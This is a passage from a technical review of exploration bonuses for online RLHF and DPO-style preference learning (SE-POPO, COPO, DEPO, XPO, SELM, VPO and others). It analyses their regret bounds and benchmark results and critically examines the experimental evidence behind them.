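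In other respects it behaves like the earlier bonuses. Take the earlier example, in which A and B are tied and nobody has seen C, with the reference policy as the sampler. If $c$ is the policy's probability of C, which starts at 0.01, and $d$ is the log-ratio of C minus that of A, the expectation equals

$$\tfrac12 + (c-0.01)\big(\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12\big).$$

The two factors always have the same sign, so the bonus is smallest at the reference policy and has zero slope there. At $\beta=0.1$, the bonus grows by 0.015 if C rises to 0.20 and by 0.0007 if C falls to 0.0005.

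*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* first bounds a regret measured in win rates. In each round, this regret is the difference between how often the best response $y^*$ would beat the sampler's response and how often the current policy's response does. With the sampler fixed for $T$ rounds, the total is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT\,\log\tfrac{T}{d}\,\log\tfrac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}} \;+\; \beta\,T\,C_{\text{KL}}.$$

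The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy with the highest plain reward. There is no factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$, because this regret does not require converting errors in win rates into errors in reward.

### From win rates to rewards

Developers want high reward and not just a high win rate against one opponent, so the proof still has to make this conversion. A lemma shows when it is cheap. If $r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\le 1$ and $R_{\max}\ge1$, then

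$$r^*(x,y^*)-r^*(x,y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\big[P(y^*\succ y'\mid x)-P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The condition means that $y$ beats the sampler's response $y'$ at most 73% of the time. Three cases cover everything:

- If $y^*$ beats $y'$ more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. The reward gap on the left is at most $R_{\max}$, so the inequality holds.
- If $y$ beats $y'$ less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 5 points, because $y^*$ wins at least half its comparisons.
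- Otherwise, both responses are between ½ below and 1½ above $y'$ in reward. The logistic function has a slope of at least 0.149 there, so the reward gap is at most 6.7 times the difference in win rates.

The condition is essential. If $y'$, $y$ and $y^*$ have rewards of 0, 9 and 10, the win rates of $y$ and $y^*$ against $y'$ are 99.988% and 99.995%. The right-hand side is then about 0.016, although the reward gap between $y$ and $y^*$ is 1.

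SE-POPO meets the condition by improving the sampler over several intervals. It starts with the reference policy as the sampler, trains for $T$ rounds in each interval, and uses the resulting policy as the next sampler. Suppose the first sampler is 10 units below the best response, so the best response would beat it almost every time. A policy with a nearly optimal win rate must then also beat the sampler very often, and a 95% win rate requires a lead of about 3 units. The proof requires a gain of only one unit per interval, so the sampler comes within one unit of the best response after about $R_{\max}$ intervals.

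Each interval can fail on some prompts. The proof bounds the added probability of falling behind this schedule by a term of order $R_{\max}\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal R|/T}$. Over $R_{\max}$ intervals this grows to $R_{\max}^2\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal R|/T}$, and falling behind can cost up to $R_{\max}$ in reward. The final shortfall is therefore of order $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal R|/T}$. To get it below $\epsilon$, each interval needs about $dR_{\max}^6\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, and all intervals together need

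$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

XPO's bound implies that the number of comparisons grows like $R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}$. At $R_{\max}=5$, that factor is 12 billion, while SE-POPO's factor, $R_{\max}^7$, is 78,000. A sharper proof might reduce the $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in XPO's bound to $e^{R_{\max}/2}$, in which case SE-POPO's factor would be smaller only for reward ranges above about 13.

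The guarantee also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ and $C_{\text{KL}}$ to stay moderate. For text, $C_{\text{KL}}$ can be large. It is 178 if the highest-reward policy always gives one 500-token response and the reference policy gives each token of that response a probability of 0.7. In the proof, the KL term then contributes about 4.5 per round at $\beta=0.1$, although the loss in win rate can never exceed 1. The assumption of linear preference probabilities is also restrictive. A more general version of the theorem replaces $d$ with a complexity coefficient, which may grow with the reward range.

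### Why a weak opponent teaches little

SE-POPO replaces its sampler because a much-improved model's responses beat the reference policy's nearly every time, whether they are merely good or the best possible. This reasoning is supported by an experiment that compared two versions of plain iterative DPO, one drawing both responses from the current model and the other drawing one of them from the original model.

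After two rounds, the two versions beat the original model about equally often, 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After three rounds, the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%, and the average rewards were probably −0.02 and −2.63. The published table lists these two rewards in the opposite order, which contradicts the paper's conclusion and its main results for DPO.

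Drawing both responses from the current model is also risky, because the model can stop producing a good response after one misleading comparison. In theory, keeping the sampler fixed within each interval avoids both problems. The SE-POPO experiments do not test this scheme, because they use the current model as the sampler in every round.

### The tested version of SE-POPO

The full bonus needs fresh responses from the policy at every gradient step, which was too slow in practice. The experiments dropped the policy's own response and used

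$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

A lemma bounds the difference between the two expectations by $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence like $C_{\text{KL}}$. In the 500-token example, this bound is 8.9. Both expectations lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1, and the lemma provides no information in such a case.

The shortened bonus is close to XPO's, since both lower the log-probability of sampled responses. SE-POPO's bonus has weight $\alpha\beta\,\sigma'(\hat r)$, which is $\alpha\beta/4$ at the start of a round and shrinks as the implicit reward moves away from zero. With $\beta=0.1$, the initial weight was 0.0025 for SE-POPO, which used $\alpha=0.1$, and 0.001 for XPO, which used $\alpha=0.001$. Both methods halved $\alpha$ in the second round and set it to zero in the third. The experiment therefore partly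 compares a stronger bonus with a weaker one of nearly the same form.

Each run trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a separate reward model as the annotator. The same reward model determined the win rates in the first two columns below. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a large OpenAI model to compare answers with fixed reference answers, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long text. In MT-Bench, a language model grades two-turn conversations out of 10.

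| After three rounds | Held-out UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads throughout, but its lead over XPO is less than one point in the first two columns. Its clearest lead is on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark used to choose $\alpha$. SE-POPO scored highest on four of nine academic tests, DPO on three and XPO on two.

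Both bonuses also favour longer answers, because they lower the total log-probability of sampled responses. The full bonus might counteract this through the policy's own response, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

### Counting similar responses

None of these bonuses contains a record of which responses annotators have already judged. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add one. They start from a linear reward with features $\phi(x,y)$ and add a confidence margin to a policy's estimated value:

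$$\xi\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}, \qquad \|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ accumulates the feature differences between compared responses, so the margin is wide where the data say little. If the reward's weight vector has length at most $B$, the regret is at most of order

$$\big(2+e^{B}+e^{-B}\big)\,d\,\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. There is no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For a reward range of 5, $B$ is at least 2.5 and the factor in brackets is about 14, while the corresponding factor in VPO's bound is $10^{13}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

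This theorem covers an algorithm that computes the margin exactly. COPO replaces the margin with a count, $N(x,y)$, of how often a response has appeared in the data, and maximizes

$$-\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

Bai and colleagues justify the replacement with a lemma stating that the two expressions are equal when the sets of prompts and responses are finite. But the expressions are equal only if the policy always gives the same response. For example, with two equally likely responses, each seen four times, and $\lambda$ close to zero, the margin without $\xi$ is 0.35 and the count term is 0.50. The lemma also treats $\Sigma$ as a table of counts for single responses, although the matrix in the theorem records differences within pairs.

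When training uses the exact average, the count-based bonus steers the policy better than the earlier bonuses do. Let $\lambda=1$, and suppose that A and B have each appeared 99 times and C never. The expected bonus is then $0.1(1-c)+c = 0.1+0.9c$, which rises steadily with $c$, so it favours C from the first step and has no second maximum at the low end of $c$. If annotators later judge C a thousand times, C's bonus falls to 0.03, however rare C was under the reference policy.

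With a finite sample, the gradient instead raises the log-probability of each sampled response, and raises it more if the count is low. Responses missing from the sample lose probability to those in it. COPO can therefore make a rare response more likely once the model has produced it, but it does not directly help find responses the model has not produced. XPO's bonus has the opposite effect.

### Estimating the count by flipping coins

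Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so a literal count would be zero or one. Bai and colleagues instead estimate a pseudo-count with the coin flipping network, a method by Lobel and colleagues. Each time a response appears in the data, the method flips $k$ fair coins and records the results as a list of +1s and −1s. A small network $f$ then learns to predict this list from the language model's last hidden state for the prompt and response.

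The coins are random, so the network cannot do better than predict their average. If the same input has appeared $m$ times, each entry of the prediction is the mean of $m$ coin flips, and its expected square is $1/m$. Averaging over all $k$ entries gives

$$\frac{\|f(x,y)\|^2}{k}\approx\frac1m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\|f(x,y)\|^2}{k}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

The square root is the bonus, apart from $\lambda$. A response that has appeared once gets about 1, and one that has appeared four times gets about ½. The network gives similar outputs for similar hidden states, so their coin flips partly cancel and they share a count. Its hidden layers have only 32 and 20 units, too few to fit separate random labels for roughly 20,000 responses per round, so the pseudo-count probably measures how often broad kinds of response have appeared. For an entirely new kind, the training loss does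 not determine the network's output, and an output near zero would wrongly indicate a high count.

### COPO's results

COPO used SELM's data, ranker and three-round schedule. One set of runs started from a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model and the other from Llama 3. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 3 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 3 |
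|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.5% | 22.2% | 30.9% | 33.2% |
| SELM | 20.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% | 34.7% |
| COPO | 26.4% | 26.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% |

Most of COPO's advantage is present by the end of the first round, when all three methods have trained on responses from the same starting model, so better data collection cannot explain it. From then on, COPO improved by 0.5 and 1.9 points, less than DPO and much less than SELM. The bonus may have had a useful side effect on training, but these figures do not show that it found better responses to compare.

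Without the length correction, COPO's final win rate on Llama 3 was 32.9%, below SELM's 34.8%. On MT-Bench, COPO scored highest with both models, beating SELM by 0.18 and 0.07. In the last Zephyr round, its average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell slightly from a peak of 27.2%. Bai and colleagues suggest that longer sentences can count as novel.

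On Llama 3, the final length-controlled win rate varied with the bonus weight $\alpha$: it was 33.8% with $\alpha=0.01$, 35.5% with 0.1 and 34.8% with 0.5. The result for the smallest weight was close to that of plain DPO, as one would expect.

### A confidence margin for each pair

DEPO puts a margin inside SE-POPO's predicted win rate. Let $\psi=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ be the feature difference between two responses, and let $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$ summarize the comparisons so far. The bonus is

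$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')+b_t\big)\Big], \qquad b_t=w_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi},$$

where $w_t$ sets the width of the confidence interval. With $\lambda=1$ and feature differences of length 1, the square root starts at 1 in every direction. After 99 comparisons along one direction it is 0.1 there and still 1 in any perpendicular direction.

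DEPO takes its features from a frozen copy of the starting model. It averages the last-layer hidden states over the response and uses a random projection to reduce the result to 512 numbers. The matrix therefore has only 262,144 entries (512 × 512), and DEPO updates its inverse after each comparison with a standard formula.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves two bounds on the regret in win rates. If $S$ is the largest allowed length of the reward's weight vector, the general bound is

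$$\widetilde O\Big(\sqrt T\,\log\tfrac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}+e^{O(S)}\,d\,\sqrt T\Big).$$

The exponential factor is back because DEPO assumes linear rewards instead of linear preference probabilities, and its margin has to cover errors in reward. The other bound, meant to adapt to the data, assumes that every direction in feature space keeps receiving at least an amount $\gamma$ of new data on average. It replaces the second term with

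$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\,\Big(\sqrt{T/\gamma}+1/\gamma^2\Big).$$

This cannot improve on the general bound by more than logarithmic factors. Feature differences have length at most 1, and their average squared length is divided among $d$ directions, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$ and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$. The assumption also removes much of the exploration problem, because it requires the sampled pairs to keep covering every direction.

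### What DEPO's training formula does

The practical algorithm again avoids fresh samples. For each stored pair $(y_s,y'_s)$, it adds to the objective

$$\alpha\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_s\mid x_s)}+b_t(x_s,y_s,y'_s)\right).$$

As printed, this bonus raises the probability of the sampler's response, while the derivation and SE-POPO's shortened bonus both lower it. The sign may be a misprint. If the experiments used the printed sign, the bonus reinforced responses the model had already produced.

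The margin also has little influence, whatever its sign. It depends on a stored pair, not on the policy being trained, so it affects the gradient only by changing the slope of the logistic function. DEPO sets $w_t$ so that the median pair has a margin of about 0.02 in every round, which changes that pair's gradient by at most about 2%. Because the median is fixed, the typical margin does not shrink as data accumulate, unlike an ordinary confidence interval.

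### DEPO's three-round comparison

The main experiment used the same base model, prompts and annotator as SE-POPO's. The starting model scored 32.4% on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. The last three columns show win rates after the third round.

| | GPQA, round 1 | GPQA, round 2 | GPQA, round 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Held-out UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval prompts |
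|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.8% | 30.8% | 31.2% | 36.1% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| XPO | 32.5% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 38.2% | 72.9% | 91.6% |
| SE-POPO | 32.4% | 31.7% | 31.9% | 40.1% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| DEPO | 32.8% | 32.2% | 32.5% | 41.6% | 74.1% | 92.8% |

All four methods' GPQA scores fell in the second round. The paper attributes the dip to exploration of uncertain regions and says that every method recovered in the third round. But DPO, which has no bonus, fell the most, and XPO fell again in the third round. DPO's drop was about nine questions and DEPO's about three, both within the sampling error of a test this size.

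DEPO scores 1.4 points higher than SE-POPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, with stated uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.7. The baselines' scores on this benchmark are within 0.05 points of those in SE-POPO's study. Independent training runs would rarely agree so closely, so DEPO's comparison probably reuses earlier results.

That matters because DEPO's main results used $\beta=0.03$, while SE-POPO's study used 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, DEPO scored 92.3% on the AlpacaEval prompts, 63.1% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 77.3% on the school-mathematics test GSM8K. SE-POPO's scores in the same study were 92.4%, 63.2% and 77.6%. DEPO's advantage may therefore come from the choice of $\beta$.

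Results for different bonus weights are also hard to explain. With a tenth of the default $\alpha$, DEPO should behave more like DPO, but it did worse than DPO on win rate and average reward for both sets of prompts. Doubling the default $\alpha$ also reduced all four scores.

A direct measurement of coverage would be more informative than benchmark scores. DEPO's study reports that the effective dimension of its comparisons is 81% of the feature space's 512 dimensions, against 73% for DPO's, and that the ten strongest directions contain 59% of the total variation. These figures are incompatible under the stated definitions, because if ten directions contain 59% of the variation, the effective dimension is at most 29, or about 6% of 512.

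DEPO's largest lead is on LiveCodeBench programming problems, where the preferred program in each pair was the one that passed more test cases. Starting from a Qwen coding model with seven billion weights, DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones. XPO, the next best method, solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. This is better evidence than a small lead with a language-model judge, but it does not show whether the margin caused the gain.

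### Coverage with a second objective

Exploration can also matter when a model has to limit harmful or otherwise undesirable output. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) maximize reward while keeping the expected cost of responses below a threshold. One dataset records which response has the higher reward, and another records which has the higher cost. Their offline method, PD-DPO, first trains a policy on the reward comparisons, then uses that policy's implicit reward to train a second policy on the cost comparisons. An adjustable multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward.

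The offline guarantee contains terms such as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\|\phi(x,y)\|_{(\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}}\big]$$

for each dataset, with $\pi^*$ here the best policy that satisfies the cost limit and $\gamma$ a small regularization constant. These terms are large if the comparisons rarely include the responses that $\pi^*$ would give. Good coverage of reward is not enough, because a response with a well-known reward may still have an unknown cost.

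The online version, O-PD-DPO, collects new comparisons in each iteration and adds exploration bonuses to the DPO-style objectives. Wei and colleagues prove guarantees for it that do not depend on the coverage of an initial dataset, and they describe these as the first for this constrained problem. The offline analysis gives every prompt-response pair its own feature, so its bound grows with the number of possible pairs, which is enormous for text.

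### Choosing informative pairs with a separate reward model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit uncertainty estimates and does not use DPO. Its method keeps a separate reward model and updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 choices. It extends Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 ensemble method by also training the language model.

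The reward model is an epistemic neural network, a network that can give several plausible predictions for the same input. A shared body feeds one main output network and an ensemble of 100 others. Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random one, which helps the members' predictions differ where data are scarce. The added parts increase the number of weights by less than 5%. Because the ensemble members all use the body's features, the differences between their predictions do not capture uncertainty about those features.

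For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Every ensemble member predicts the probability that one response in a pair beats the other, and the method sends the annotator the pair with the highest variance in these predictions. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all predict 50%, the variance is zero, because every member rates the two responses as equally good.

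For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The responses in the second pair give different answers, and the annotator's choice decides between them. Unlike an optimism bonus, selecting pairs by variance favours neither response. The language model then trains on the main reward estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty.

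### Measured and projected savings

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. They simulated annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, using a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They then used the same simulator to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version on 1,000 separate prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the exploring method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels was measured only with simulated annotators.

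The thousandfold saving in the same paper is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They then extended the curves to estimate that one million choices with exploration would match one billion without it. This takes the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its last measurement and assumes that both methods approach a perfect win rate in the same mathematical form.

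The measured tenfold saving also reflects several changes, not exploration alone. The offline method collects every response from the starting model, whereas the exploring method also learns online. To isolate the effect of exploration, Asghari and colleagues ran an online version that chose two of the 16 responses at random and had no uncertainty model. The gap between this version and the exploring one is clear in the published curves, but the paper doesn't state it as a multiple. A larger output network does not explain the gap, since it did not help the other methods.

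Two further ablations concern online learning. Updating the policy directly, without a reward model, still improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of online learning with a reward model. Removing a small positive constant from the training signal, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge", made performance collapse after a number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint made the collapse less severe but gave worse results than the nudge.

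The method needs fewer labels but more computation. For each batch of 64 labels, the online algorithm generates 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 32 responses per label. This is worthwhile when people supply the labels, but less clearly so when a small ranking model does, as in most experiments with DPO bonuses.

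## What experiments show about scores and generated text

In their original studies, XPO and SELM scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than online DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, and VPO matched it. Two training runs of the same method can differ by that much. When Li and colleagues later compared the methods under one reward model, none of the three beat DPO on both starting models. Their own bonuses did somewhat better, with the largest gains on hard mathematics problems, but the mathematics test did not include XPO, VPO or SELM. The generated text also changes slightly, though the measurements do not show whether the bonuses steer models toward responses of uncertain quality.

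### The original results

The original 2024 experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each experiment trained a model with a bonus for three rounds and compared it with a DPO baseline that used the same amount of data. An eight-billion-parameter preference model labelled XPO's pairs, while SELM and VPO used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the bonus's lead over DPO, in percentage points, after each round.

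| | DPO, final | With bonus, final | Lead, round 1 | Lead, round 2 | Lead, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO (Llama 3) | 27.33% | 29.35% | −1.13 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| SELM (Zephyr) | 22.19% | 24.25% | −0.01 | −0.28 | 2.06 |
| SELM (Llama 3) | 33.17% | 34.67% | 0.20 | −0.38 | 1.50 |
| VPO (Zephyr) | 22.19% | 22.15% | 2.00 | −0.28 | −0.04 |

The two Llama 3 rows start from different models. XPO started from a model trained only on example answers, which scored 9.1%, and SELM started from Meta's finished chat model, which scored 22.9%.

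Most of the improvement in each study came from DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that SELM raised the scores of its two base models by 16.2 and 11.8 points, while DPO alone raised them by 14.2 and 10.3. The corresponding gains for XPO are 20.3 points with the bonus and 18.3 without it.

As with COPO, better data collection cannot yet have helped in the first round, so any difference there must come from chance or from a direct effect of the bonus on training. The first-round differences range from −1.1 to 2.0 points, about as large as the final leads. XPO starts behind and then pulls ahead, as one would expect if exploration helped later. SELM also gained its lead late, but it was slightly behind DPO after two rounds with both models.

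VPO's comparison is weaker than the other two because Cen and colleagues took the DPO figures from SELM's study instead of training their own baseline, and they reported VPO's results from the better of two ranking schemes. Their claim to beat DPO on AlpacaEval is based on VPO's first-round score of 22.53%. VPO's published second-round win rates are identical to SELM's, at 21.84% with the length correction and 18.78% without it. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

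Differences on other benchmarks are similar or smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as judge, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO 24.9. Xie and colleagues also ran nine academic tests. XPO did better on the five in their main table, with the largest gap on GSM8K, where it scored 76.0% and DPO 72.9%. DPO did better on the four in the appendix, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 61.8% and XPO 59.7%. The two methods' averages over all nine tests are 59.6% and 59.5%. SELM's averages over six academic tests were higher than DPO's by 0.5 points on Zephyr and 0.2 on Llama 3.

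Longer answers do not explain SELM's lead. Answers from its final Zephyr model averaged 1,694 characters, compared with 1,717 for DPO, and answers from its Llama 3 model averaged 1,948, compared with 1,930 for DPO.

A simpler way to search for better responses is to sample more of them. An earlier model, trained from the same starting model as XPO, used the best and worst of eight responses per prompt for the comparison. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 4.4 points above the DPO baseline that sampled two responses, so the extra sampling may have helped more than the bonus on this benchmark. However, it needed four times as many responses and scored only 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

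VPO's reversed bonus, which enforces caution on a fixed dataset, had a clearer effect. Cen and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, pairing each correct answer with every wrong one. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 steps, while VPO's held up through all 3,000. The calibration policy consisted of the correct answers, so the extra term amounted to ordinary training on them. The result supports caution with a fixed dataset but is not evidence about exploration.

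### How much training runs vary

Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates on both chat benchmarks by up to 3 or 4 points. XPO's two-point lead comes from one run of each method, so it could easily be due to chance. AlpacaEval also has only 805 prompts, which adds a sampling error of up to about 1.6 points to a win rate near 30%, although part of this error cancels when both models answer the same prompts.

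Zhang and colleagues label the results in their table as averages of three runs, but in the text they mention averaging only for MT-Bench. They do not say whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation, and they do not report how much the results varied between runs.

The tuning may also have favoured SELM slightly. Zhang and colleagues first searched for the best batch size, learning rate and number of rounds for DPO, then gave SELM the same settings, which made DPO a strong baseline. But they also tried four values of $\alpha$ for SELM and kept the one with the highest average reward on held-out prompts. Even if the bonus did nothing, the best of four runs would tend to look better than a single DPO run.

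### A comparison under one reward model

Li and colleagues trained models with DPO and with each of the bonuses, using the same three-round procedure and starting from a Mistral chat model and a Llama 3 model with fine-tuning only. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B labelled every pair of responses. To evaluate each trained model, they sampled 64 responses to each held-out UltraFeedback prompt and measured the average reward and the win rate against the starting model. They apparently used the same reward model for this, in which case the scores show how well each method did according to the model that labelled its training data.

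| | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, average reward | Llama 3, win rate | Llama 3, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 0.7480 | 73.11% | 0.8050 |
| SELM | 77.56% | 0.7530 | 74.19% | 0.8126 |
| XPO | 79.71% | 0.7492 | 72.40% | 0.8119 |
| VPO | 78.57% | 0.7426 | 71.61% | 0.7971 |
| New bonuses | 79.71–81.00% | 0.7542–0.7559 | 74.34–74.98% | 0.8080–0.8156 |

In win rate, XPO beat DPO on Mistral and lost to it on Llama 3, while SELM did the reverse. VPO matched DPO on Mistral and was 1.5 points behind on Llama 3. The difference from DPO averages −0.1 points across the three bonuses and two models. SELM and XPO had higher average rewards than DPO on both models, but by less than 0.01 each time.

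Li and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, but only for DPO and their own bonuses. DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama 3. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, two runs of the same method will differ by two points or more about 28% of the time, and reliably detecting a true two-point difference between methods would take about seven runs of each. Every difference between DPO and the three original bonuses in the table is smaller than two points and comes from one run of each method.

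### How solid the new bonuses' gains are

Over the five runs, Li and colleagues' bonuses beat DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama 3. They report 18 significance tests, including tests of two other penalties, and 13 have p-values below 0.05. The smallest p-value is 0.003, roughly the threshold that a strict correction for 18 tests would set. The results point fairly consistently in one direction, but few would be convincing alone.

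Li and colleagues also chose the weight of each bonus by comparing the performance of up to five values. Even if five values work equally well, the best of five runs will score on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, a difference of 1 to 1.5 points here. The five repeated runs avoid this problem if Li and colleagues fixed the weights first and then started new runs.

One of the repeated comparisons provides indirect evidence about the original bonuses, because with the forward KL penalty, Li and colleagues' reciprocal bonus has the same formula as SELM's, though they computed it only on rejected responses. It beat DPO with the same penalty by 1.0 point on Mistral (p = 0.027) and 1.4 on Llama 3 (p = 0.037). But results are much worse with the forward KL penalty than with the usual one, especially on Mistral, where DPO's average win rate falls from 77.5% to 50.8%. These small gains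 may therefore not carry over to ordinary DPO.

Some of the gain comes from lowering the probability of rejected responses. When Li and colleagues computed the bonuses on all responses instead of only the rejected ones, the win rate was lower in all nine comparisons, by up to 2.6 points. With the usual KL penalty on Mistral, the linear bonus beat DPO by 2.6 points when applied to rejected responses and by 1.4 when applied to all responses. Part of the effect may therefore come from simply strengthening ordinary preference training.

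The direction in which a bonus pushes the policy may also matter. Li and colleagues tested the uncalibrated bonus that they criticize on theoretical grounds. Under the usual KL penalty, where this bonus has no effect, they list the same scores for it as for DPO. Under the Hellinger and forward KL penalties, where it pulls the policy toward the reference policy, it scored 1.2 to 3.6 points below DPO in three of four cases and slightly above it in the fourth.

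Results on other benchmarks varied by bonus. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with Llama 3 and the usual penalty, DPO scored 25.7% and the three new bonuses scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9%. The bonus that scored lowest there had the highest win rate on UltraFeedback and the best score on a set of 500 mathematics problems, at 71.0% against DPO's 67.6%. Li and colleagues did not include XPO, SELM or VPO in these tests.

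### Oscillating win rates

Higher scores could come from a useful side effect of the bonus on training, so it helps to look at what the models write. In their summarization experiment, Cen and colleagues measured every 1,000 steps how often each model beat its starting version. VPO's win rate oscillated more than online DPO's, and more with $\alpha=0.1$ than with 0.01, but VPO had overtaken DPO by the end of training. In a direct comparison at step 5,000, the model with the larger bonus did better.

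Cen and colleagues conjecture that the bonus makes the model collect more unexplored responses, which delays learning at first and improves coverage later. This would fit the curves, but unstable training would fit them too. The bonus keeps lowering the probability of old rejected responses, and if it is too strong, it could make the model worse for a while without leading it to anything new. Some of the oscillation may also be noise, since each curve has only about five measurements and no runs were repeated.

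Examining the summaries would help to settle whether the dips reflect exploration. If they do, the model should be producing new kinds of summary at those points, and the labels should then change which kinds it produces more often. The win rate doesn't measure either change. The judge was also the same PaLM 2 model that labelled the training pairs, so a rising curve may partly reflect adaptation to the judge's preferences.

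### Reward distributions

Zhang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for SELM on Zephyr. With $\alpha=0.0001$, the model behaved much like one trained with DPO. Large values made it less effective, which they attribute to excessive optimism. They also generated one response to each of about 2,000 held-out prompts and scored the responses with PairRM. The distribution of scores shifted upward from round to round, and in the second round it was also higher with a larger $\alpha$.

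They interpret the upward movement as exploration followed by exploitation. But preference training should raise PairRM's scores with or without exploration, because PairRM supplied the training labels. PairRM also returns a single score with no measure of uncertainty. The responses came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so they show one answer per prompt and not the variety the model would produce when sampling.

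Another of their measurements uses the implicit reward. They sampled three responses per prompt from the second-round SELM and DPO models and found higher average implicit rewards for SELM on most prompts. They describe this as active exploration of high-reward responses. If each model scores its own responses, however, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

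A higher value then means only that the model has moved further from its reference policy, whether toward good or bad responses.

After the first round, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected responses in held-out data. Both models had the same reference policy in that round, so SELM also gave these responses higher probability. A bonus that lowers the probability of the model's own text could plausibly have this effect, since other models had written the dataset's responses. But because the increase covered both chosen and rejected responses, it does not support the claim that the bonus selectively favors promising text.

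### Rarer responses

Li and colleagues measured how likely each response from the last round was under the reference policy. Models trained with their bonuses produced more responses with a low $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than models trained with DPO, so the bonuses moved the models toward text that the reference policy rarely generates. They made this comparison only between their own bonuses and DPO.

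The average of this measure splits into two parts:

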